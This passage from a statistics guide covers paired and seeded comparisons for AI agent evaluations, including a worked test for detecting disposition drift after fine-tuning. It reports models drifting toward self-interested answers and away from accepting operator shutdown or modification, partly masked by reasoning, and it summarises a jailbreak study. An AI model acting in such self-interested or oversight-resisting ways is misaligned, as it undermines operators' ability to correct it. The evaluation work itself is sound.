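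Win rates have the same problem, as Corvelo Benz and colleagues found when shared draws changed a ranking of Llama models. Goldsman and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by defining a system's chance of being best as the probability that its output is the largest when all the outputs are independent. They also describe a method that compares every combination of runs instead of only the runs with matching numbers. An evaluator who has several seeds per task can similarly use pairs with different seeds to estimate the win rate under independent draws, and pairs with the same seed to estimate it under shared draws.

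### What the interval covers

A confidence interval reflects only the sources of randomness that the evaluator sampled afresh. Ten seeds in one simulated town support a claim only about that town, and repeated runs of 50 fixed tasks support a claim only about those tasks. Wang criticizes the published intervals for Terminal-Bench, a test with fewer than 100 agent tasks, because they account only for noise between runs, not for the choice of tasks.

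The unit of analysis should be the largest block of episodes that share something random. If the blocks are unequal or the score is complicated, cluster resampling gives an interval without a special formula:

1. List the blocks, such as tasks or groups of related tasks.
2. Draw the same number of blocks at random with replacement, keeping every episode from both arms in each one.
3. Recalculate the shift.
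4. Repeat this thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results.

Drawing single episodes instead would break up the pairs and groups, losing the correlations. If two kinds of block cut across each other, the evaluator has to resample both. Sakib did this by drawing whole pairs of training runs and whole tasks with all their fault schedules.

Resampling is unreliable when there are few blocks. In Sakib's comparison of training with shared and separate tool faults, the three pairs of runs gave gains of 5.4, −0.2 and 5.9 points. Resampling gave an interval of −0.4 to 7.8 points for the average gain, while a t interval on the three differences is twice as wide, from −4.7 to 12.1. If all three differences had been positive, resampling the training runs alone could never have produced a negative average, even though three pairs would all favor the same method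 a quarter of the time if each method were equally likely to win.

For a test like Siren, with 26 flawed sandboxes, an evaluator could average the paired differences within each sandbox and calculate a t interval from the 26 averages. Leaving out one group at a time is a useful further check. When Kotawala did this with the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro, the number of unresolved comparisons stayed at six for 11 of the omitted subjects and fell to five for the other three.

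Some evaluators run an entire test five times and report how much the five totals vary. This is a very imprecise estimate of sampling noise. In a simulation by Wang with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate was about 500 times less variable when the noise was calculated for each question and then averaged. This per-question method requires a separate seed for each question because it doesn't measure noise that moves all the scores together.

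### Several updates and one baseline

Evaluators often compare several candidate updates with the same old agent. Let A be the old agent's measured rate, and B and C the rates of two updates. Chen (2001), in *Using Common Random Numbers for Indifference-Zone Selection*, works out how the two comparisons are related:

Cov(B − A, C − A) = Cov(B, C) − Cov(B, A) − Cov(A, C) + Var(A).

When two updates are each compared with the same old agent and all arms are independent, the covariance between the two differences is Var(A), the variance of the old agent's result. If the arms also have equal variances, the differences have a correlation of one half. If the old agent happens to misbehave unusually little in the test, every update looks worse than it is, so four significant results that share this baseline are weaker evidence than four from separate experiments.

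The Bonferroni correction remains valid here. It tests each of m comparisons at the 5/m percent level. The chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, however the errors are correlated. With four updates and one baseline, the threshold rises from 1.96 to 2.50 standard errors, and each comparison needs about 42 percent more pairs than it would without correction. Comparing all five arms with one another makes ten comparisons and raises that increase to about 70 percent. Holm's method is also valid under any correlation and is never stricter than Bonferroni. It tests the smallest p-value at 5/m percent, the next at 5/(m − 1) percent, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that misses its threshold.

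*Using Common Random Numbers and Control Variates in Multiple-Comparison Procedures* (1991) adapts three standard methods to correlated runs, including one for comparing several designs with a control.

A selection procedure picks the best of several arms with a stated probability of being right, provided the best arm leads by at least a margin the analyst has chosen. Many of these procedures assume independent arms and set the number of runs from each arm's own variance, so correlation between arms doesn't reduce the number of runs. In one of Chen's experiments with ten systems, such a procedure used about 5,200 to 5,300 runs with or without shared draws. It picked the best system in all 10,000 trials with shared draws, compared with 99.3 percent without them.

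Nelson and Matejcik (1995), in *Using Common Random Numbers for Indifference-Zone Selection and Multiple Comparisons in Simulation*, give two procedures that use the correlation to reduce the number of runs. One uses the Bonferroni inequality, so its error rate never exceeds the stated one. The other is exact only if the correlations follow a pattern called sphericity. Chick and Inoue (2000), in *New Results on Procedures That Select the Best System Using CRN*, write the pattern as

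Var(Xᵢ) = 2φᵢ + τ² and Cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) = φᵢ + φⱼ.

The φ terms cancel in Var(Xᵢ − Xⱼ), leaving 2τ². Sphericity therefore implies that the difference between any two arms has the same variance. Assuming it can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. In a problem with five inventory policies, Chick and Inoue found that a Bonferroni procedure required 2,565 more runs after the pilot, while Nelson and Matejcik's second procedure, which assumes sphericity, required 1,025 at the same settings.

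Results from language models can be far from this pattern, because some pairs of models disagree much more often than others, as the MMLU-Pro rankings showed. Nelson and Matejcik found their procedure robust to departures from sphericity, but they acknowledge its error rate may then be slightly too high. With only a few arms, Bonferroni is the safer choice.

### Looking at results as they arrive

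An evaluator who tests for a shift after every batch and stops at the first significant result has several chances of a false alarm. With five evenly spaced tests, the false-alarm rate is about 14 percent instead of 5.

Sequential tests allow for repeated checks, and they should track the paired differences instead of the two separate rates. In one kind, the evaluator starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets a fifth of the current total on each discordant pair that only the new agent will show the behavior. The total grows by 20 percent after a win and shrinks by 20 percent after a loss. If there is no shift, the bets are fair, and the chance that the total ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore check the total after every pair. To look for shifts in both directions, the evaluator splits the starting money between two opposite bets.

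In the running example, about 60 percent of discordant pairs go against the new agent. At that rate, the bet takes roughly 180 discordant pairs on average to reach the target, which means about 1,800 pairs of episodes. This is close to the 1,925 that the fixed design needs, but some evaluations would take much longer. The tasks have to come in random order, since stopping early in a sorted list could leave out whole types of task.

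The right stake depends on the size of the shift, so Kotawala uses a test that averages over many possible stakes. For a pair of models 2.4 points apart, simulated evaluations reached the threshold after about 1,000 to 5,000 questions, while a fixed design needed 2,362. On MMLU-Pro, allowing for continuous monitoring multiplied the number of questions required by 2.15. Telling the fifth- and sixth-place models apart then required about 12,400 questions, slightly more than the benchmark has, although an ordinary significance test gives their difference a p-value of 0.00006.

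If the evaluator only has to choose between two versions, a procedure by Kim and Nelson, which *Review on Ranking and Selection* (2020) describes, can stop earlier. It adds up the paired differences, which for a yes-or-no behavior gives one arm's lead in discordant pairs. After n pairs, the evaluator stops if that lead is greater than

h²S²/(2δ) − δn/2,

where S² is the variance of the paired differences in a pilot of n₀ pairs and δ is the smallest shift that matters. For two arms and an error probability α, h² = (n₀ − 1) × [(2α)^(−2/(n₀ − 1)) − 1].

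With a pilot of 200 pairs, a variance of 0.098, α of 5 percent and a δ of 2 points, the limit after n pairs is 11.4 − 0.01n. An arm that leads by ten after the pilot wins at once, and the procedure stops by about 1,140 pairs. With independent arms, the maximum would be about 2,280. The procedure assumes that differences follow a bell curve, so these numbers are approximate for yes-or-no scores. It always picks a winner, even between identical agents, so its result is not evidence of a shift.

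### Claiming that nothing changed

To claim that an update left a behavior unchanged, the evaluator has to choose an equivalence margin, Δ, which is the largest shift that would be too small to matter. *Comparing System Configurations* gives the rule: the two systems have no practical difference if the whole interval for the difference lies between −Δ and Δ. A 90 percent interval is enough to keep the chance of a false claim at 5 percent. If the true shift is zero, an 80 percent chance of success requires

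N = (1.645 + 1.28)² × Var(B − A)/Δ².

When two agents both have a rate of 10 percent and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the paired difference is 0.09. Showing that their rates are within 2 points of each other then takes about 1,930 pairs, compared with 3,850 episodes per arm without correlation. Halving that margin takes four times as many pairs. If the true shift is 1 point, showing that it is within 2 points takes about 5,800 pairs.

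With very strong coupling, a claim of no change needs far fewer pairs, because the shift can't be larger than the discordance rate. Suppose a developer compresses a model and runs 150 pairs of episodes with shared draws, and the outcomes match in every pair. If the true discordance rate were 2 percent, the chance of no discordant pairs would be 0.98¹⁵⁰, or 4.8 percent. The developer can therefore rule out a shift of 2 points or more with 95 percent confidence, using 150 pairs instead of 1,930. This only works if the agents rarely diverge, which is more likely for short answers than for long episodes.

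A one-sided version, called a non-inferiority test, checks only that a change hasn't made performance worse by more than the margin. Sakib used one to check whether training with shared faults made agents worse at handling new types of fault. The margin was 3 points, and the 90 percent interval for the difference in success rates ran from −0.4 to 5.2 points. The training passed, but the result doesn't establish equivalence, because the interval includes improvements of more than 3 points. The interval also comes from only three pairs of training runs.

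The margin should reflect the consequences of a shift that size. A 2-point margin may be reasonable for a behavior that occurs 30 percent of the time, but if the behavior occurs 1 percent of the time, the same margin would allow its rate to triple.

### Decisions that have to come first

Variance reduction gives an evaluator many choices, and any of them can be used to get a preferred result. Someone who compares two identical agents on 20 independent sets of seeds has a 64 percent chance of finding a difference that is significant at the 5 percent level in at least one set. Trying several control variates or ways of grouping tasks has a similar effect, as does fitting a value estimate to the results it corrects. The problem is subtler when developers test every version on the same few seeds. They may keep updates that happen to do well on those seeds, so the final comparison needs new ones.

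An evaluator can still use a pilot to choose the design and the sample size, and then include the pilot pairs in the final test, if they look only at the total number of discordant pairs. That total shows how well the coupling works but not which arm is ahead.

Sakib had two outside services timestamp the registered hypotheses and decision rules. Sakib also discloses what happened before registration, including looks at the final test tasks and a completed pilot run that counted toward the results. A registered rule can still be weak. One required an average gain of at least 5 points and a positive gain in every pair of runs. The result met this rule with an average gain of 5.4 points, but the 95 percent interval ran from −1.0 to 12.2.

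### What a report should state

The table lists what readers need in order to judge a paired comparison, with invented entries based on the running example.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Where the tasks came from | 1,925 tasks picked at random from a pool of 6,000, no two from the same scenario |
| What the arms shared | Tasks and fault schedules, with a new schedule for each task |
| What varied separately | Token sampling, judge grades |
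| Both rates, and the shift with its interval | 10.0% and 12.0%; shift of 2.0 points, 95% interval 0.6 to 3.4 |
| Unit of analysis | The task |
| Discordant pairs in each direction | 114 only with the new agent, 76 only with the old |
| The old agent against itself | 88 and 91 discordant pairs under the same coupling |
| Number of comparisons and looks | One comparison, tested once at the end |
| Margin for a claim of no change | 1 point, chosen before the first episode |
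| Decisions made after seeing results | None |
| Versions, software and hardware | The same server program and processor type for both arms |

The last item can matter as much as the change under test. When Sakib repeated one training run on a different type of processor, its average success rate on validation tasks rose from 85.2 to 90.2 percent. The two training methods in that part of the study differed by only 0.3 points.

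Evaluators should also publish the score of every episode with its task and seed, as Wang recommends for question-level results. Other researchers can then pair a new agent with an old one on the same tasks. They can't make a paired comparison from each agent's published rate and error bar, because those don't include the covariance between the agents' scores.

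## A test for a small drift, worked through

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) presents a test for small changes in behavior after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. The test gives both arms the same questions but separate random draws. Kaplan also measured where the noise came from, so we can estimate what shared draws would add.

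### Thirty questions, each asked six ways

The test covers two models. Qwen3.5-9B can write out its reasoning before it answers, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct always answers directly. Both answer chat questions rather than carry out agent tasks. Thirty questions, called stems, concern self-interest, such as whether the model would turn down access its task doesn't need. Each stem has six paraphrases, which makes 180 probes. Another 30 stems, also with six paraphrases each, concern whether the model accepts being stopped or modified by its operator. A third set has 35 harmful requests without paraphrases. A separate language model, the classifier, labels each reply as aligned or not, and drift is the change in the percentage of aligned replies.

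Kaplan chose self-interest and oversight after a preliminary run on seven kinds of behavior. In that run, harmful fine-tuning lowered the self-interest score by about 18 points, but the average over all seven fell by only 2.6 points, well within the noise. Because the largest of several noisy effects is usually an overestimate, Kaplan wrote new stems for the main test. The self-interest drift on the new stems was 12 points.

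To produce drift of known strength, Kaplan fine-tuned the models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. The reference arm was trained on correct answers to the same questions. This controls for the effect of fine-tuning itself, which can change behavior even when the data are harmless. Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 19 points after training on correct advice alone.

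Every arm answered every probe twice, so a comparison on one set of stems uses 360 pairs of replies. Kaplan calculated intervals by resampling whole stems, because paraphrases of one question tend to get similar answers.

### What the test can detect

The two samples from one arm are independent draws from the same model, so their true difference is zero. Across 40 arms, they typically differed by about 3 points on self-interest, and the 95 percent interval excluded zero in two cases, the number expected by chance. Little of this noise came from the classifier. When it rescored 600 replies, it gave the same label 98.5 percent of the time, and its inconsistency accounted for 2 to 16 percent of the variance of a paired comparison between single replies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) had found a similar share, 8 to 12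 percent, for a judge that graded answers on a 7-point scale.

The table gives the minimum detectable shift, in points, for comparisons in which little or no drift appeared.

| Model | Self-interest | Accepting oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 2.5–3.2 | 5.2–5.7 | 11.1–14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 6.5–8.0 | 8.6–8.7 | 21.7–23.3 |
| Llama | 8.3–10.8 | 7.6–11.3 | 19.6–20.5 |

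With reasoning on, Qwen gives the aligned answer to about 95 percent of the self-interest probes, so its scores vary little and a drift of 3 points is detectable. The aligned rate is about 85 percent for Qwen with reasoning off and about 63 percent for Llama. Detecting a 5-point drift in these two cases would take 50 to 140 stems.

### Reasoning hid the drift

The next table shows the drift on self-interest, relative to the fine-tune on correct advice.

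| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen seemed unaffected until 90 percent of the answers were harmful, but with reasoning off, the same weights drifted steadily. In a separate experiment with 75 percent harmful answers, 256 tokens of reasoning were enough to hide most of the change, reducing the drift from 20.9 to 4.7 points. A behavioral comparison therefore has to treat the reasoning setting as part of the arm, and Kaplan recommends testing with it both on and off.

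At 25 percent harmful with reasoning off, the test measured a drift of 4.7 points, with a 90 percent interval from −9.2 to 0.3, but it could reliably detect only drifts of 8.0 points or more. The drift is probably real, because it grows regularly at higher doses, but confirming a 5-point drift would take about 77 stems.

Readings of the unmodified Qwen also differed between server instances by up to about 3 points, nearly as much as the smallest drift the test could detect. Kaplan ran the reasoning-on doses and their reference on different instances, so the interval for the 75 percent dose, which lies within 3 points of zero, does not account for this variation. Running the two arms side by side on one server avoids the problem.

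### The same test with shared draws

Suppose both fine-tunes received the same seed for each probe and repeat. This would be easy to arrange because Kaplan ran them in vLLM, which accepts a seed with each request, and they share a vocabulary. The figures below are calculated from Kaplan's published results, not measured in such a test.

Kaplan attributes 82 percent of the variance between paired replies to the models' own randomness when Qwen runs without reasoning at 75 percent harmful. Shared draws can't remove that much from the variance of the measured drift. The drift averages 12 pairs of replies per stem, which shrinks the sampling noise, but real differences between stems remain. Kaplan's design effect of 2.4 captures this: the variance of the average is 2.4 times what independent replies would give. If m is the models' share of the variance between single replies and d is the design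 effect, sampling noise makes up

f = m/d

of the variance of the drift, or 0.82/2.4 = 34 percent here. If shared draws give the arms' sampling noise a correlation of ρ, the minimum detectable shift becomes

M√(1 − fρ),

where M is its present value. This assumes that the two arms have equal sampling noise, that ρ is the same for every probe, and that sharing changes neither the classifier's errors nor the differences between stems.

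The table applies the formula to self-interest at 75 percent harmful. The present values for Qwen without reasoning and for Llama come from Kaplan's 95 percent intervals. Kaplan reports a design effect of 0.9 for Qwen with reasoning. This is probably due to chance, so the calculation uses 1.

| | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models' randomness, share of variance between single replies | 84% | 82% | 96% |
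| Design effect | 1 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Models' randomness, share of variance of the drift | 84% | 34% | 56% |
| Detectable shift, no correlation (present design) | 3.2 | 13.2 | 11.7 |
| Shared draws, correlation 0.3 | 2.8 | 12.5 | 10.7 |
| Shared draws, correlation 0.6 | 2.3 | 11.8 | 9.5 |
| Four samples per probe instead of two | 2.3 | 12.0 | 9.9 |
| 60 stems instead of 30 | 2.3 | 9.3 | 8.3 |

The last two designs double the number of replies, while sharing draws adds none. But for Qwen without reasoning, even a correlation of 0.6 would help only about as much as adding eight stems, and that correlation is probably not achievable at this dose. If the aligned rates were 88 and 57 percent on every probe, the highest possible correlation would be 0.43. A smaller drift would allow a higher correlation and would probably vary less between stems, so sharing draws would help more.

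Asking 60 stems once each, instead of 30 stems twice, would lower the detectable shift for Qwen without reasoning to 10.9 points with no additional replies. But it would leave no second sample for the null test.

### Why long reasoning works against sharing

By this calculation, sharing draws would help most when Qwen reasons, because sampling noise then causes most of the variance. But long reasoning also gives the two texts more chances to diverge before the answer. When Kaplan limited reasoning to 4,096 tokens, Qwen had not finished in 36 to 46 percent of runs. If an update changes each token's distribution by 0.001, as in the earlier example, even the best token-by-token rule would keep two 4,096-token texts identical less than 2 percent of the time.

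Two runs of the same model can diverge much sooner. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* reports that at temperature zero, half the diverging pairs of runs had diverged by token 32 for one coding agent and by token 56 for another. In one pair, the first 93 tokens of reasoning were identical. Then one run wrote "Let me search" and the other "Let me check", which led to different first commands, and only the second run solved the task. These runs involved no random choice of tokens, so a shared seed could not have prevented them from diverging.

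Whether two texts diverge depends on near-ties between tokens as well as on length. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models in two number formats, always taking the most probable token, and 49 to 100 percent of the outputs differed. For one small model, the gap between the top two tokens was typically about 0.00001 where outputs diverged and 5.9 at matched points where they agreed.

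Two outputs can get the same score even when their text differs. In the same study, a Qwen model wrote identical text in both formats for only 26.2 percent of the HumanEval programming problems, but its programs had the same pass-or-fail result on 97.6 percent. Much of this agreement probably comes from problems that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. Giving both arms the same tasks already captures that part of the agreement.

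Llama is therefore the best candidate for shared draws in Kaplan's test, because its replies have no reasoning phase and sampling noise still makes up more than half the variance of the drift. A correlation of 0.3 seems a reasonable guess, since Zhang and colleagues found a gain of about that size when they shared draws token by token between a base model and its later checkpoints.

### A null test that always reads zero

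If the two samples of one model in the null test receive the same draws, their difference is always zero, as in Corvelo Benz and colleagues' example of two identical copies. That zero doesn't measure the noise between two different models, so an evaluator who took it as the noise level would count a change in a single reply as real drift.

A run with identical draws is still a good check that the seeds control everything they should. The evaluator should estimate the noise from the spread of the paired differences across stems or tasks. A null test that checks the whole procedure for false alarms needs two arms that behave alike on average but produce different text.

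The simplest check is to keep Kaplan's null test but give the two samples independent draws. Their true difference is zero, so the spread of the measured differences shows how noisy the comparison would be without shared draws. The coupled comparison should be less noisy.

Another option is to fine-tune the model twice on the same data with different random seeds, then give both versions the same draws at test time. Their texts will diverge much as they would after a real update, but their true behavior rates may also differ. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated fine-tuning runs with five seeds. In the most extreme case, the share of unsafe requests that the model fulfilled ranged from 73 to 82 percent across seeds, although sampling noise in the test contributed to that range.

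Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, separated two effects of the seed by testing 150 small models on jailbreak prompts, which wrap a harmful request in text meant to get past a model's safety training. When two models shared a base model and differed only in the order of later training examples, their response rates on individual prompts had a correlation of 0.984 after correction for sampling noise, so the same prompts worked on both. But the seed for that later training accounted for 19 percent of the variance between models in how often they complied overall.

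More prompts wouldn't reduce this variation, because it comes from training. A null test with two training seeds shows how much behavior changes when a developer repeats the training. One pair gives only one measurement, so the evaluator needs several pairs to estimate the typical change. That estimate helps the evaluator judge whether new data caused a drift. An evaluator who only wants to know whether two particular models differ can ignore training variation.

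Kaplan's earlier study of output quality offers another option. It used speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes tokens and the main model accepts or replaces them. Under the strict acceptance rule, the output follows the main model's probabilities exactly, apart from rounding, even though the text differs from an ordinary run. A nonzero difference therefore points to a software fault, and this check exposed two defects during development. It also found a difference of −0.14 on the 7-point scale for Llama (95 percent interval −0.27 to −0.01), which Kaplan could not explain.

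### The order of work for an agent test

1. **Run a pilot.** Run both agents on a sample of the tasks, with several repeats and full-length episodes. Give them shared seeds and the same servers, so that the pilot also yields the variance ratio described earlier.
2. **Split the variance.** Estimate how much comes from differences between tasks, the agents' sampling, the environment and the judge, after averaging over the planned number of tasks and repeats. Shares for single episodes can mislead, as Kaplan's 82 percent did.
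3. **Choose a technique for the largest part.** The table below gives the main options.
4. **Fix the analysis.** Before the main run, write down the unit of analysis, the number of tasks and repeats, the rule for seeds, the null test and any margin for claiming no change.
5. **Run both arms together.** Alternate their episodes on the same servers, with fresh draws for each pair. If several updates share one baseline, run the baseline more often. In Kaplan's earlier study, a second baseline sample reduced the correlation between the updates' scores on the same prompt from 0.49 to 0.12.
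6. **Report the achieved correlation.** Give it with the paired interval and the null result, so that readers can see whether the test was as sensitive as planned.

| Largest part of the variance | How the pilot measures it | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between tasks | Task differences that repeats can't explain | Add tasks from new scenarios |
| The agents' sampling | Repeats under the same environment draws | Share seeds if episodes are short, otherwise add repeats |
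| The environment | Episodes under the same and different fault schedules | Share the schedule, or subtract its effect |
| The judge | Several grades of each transcript | Average the grades, or add human labels |

The second step is necessary because tests differ so much. For a safety benchmark with three judge models, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* attributes 43.8 percent of the variance to differences between the judges and another 16.7 percent to their disagreement about particular items. Kaplan's figures are much lower, but they measure only how consistently one classifier scores the same reply, not how far another classifier would disagree. A paired comparison largely removes the effect of a judge's general strictness, but not the effect of a tendency to misread the new agent's style.

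The same safety study used its variance split to predict that three prompts and three judges would cut the standard error by 49 percent at nine times the cost. Running every combination of five prompts, three judges and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5 percent, at 120 times the cost of the original design.

### Setup cost and episodes saved

Sharing seeds takes almost no extra work if the evaluator already runs both models and the server accepts seeds. Sharing an environment's randomness can require days of programming, because every random event needs a label. Whether that work is worthwhile depends on how much each episode costs to run.

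Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, measured how much that price can vary. Coding agents worked on the same machine-learning task. In one comparison on a single model service, a run cost $0.08 with one agent program and $1.86 with another. Most of the gap came from differences in how much of the input the service could reuse from earlier requests.

In the running example, sharing an environment with a luck share of 0.35 saved about 1,250 episodes, worth $100 or about $2,300 at the two prices above. Assuming the programming costs $1,000, it pays for itself after 12,500 saved episodes at the lower price or about 540 at the higher one. Later comparisons can use the same setup, so a team that tests every update may recover the cost even at the lower price.

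A single small study may never recover the cost of setting up shared randomness. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that telling their agents apart would take 39 to 113 runs of each, depending on the pair. Even if shared randomness halved the larger number, it would save only 113 runs across the two agents, worth $9 or $210.
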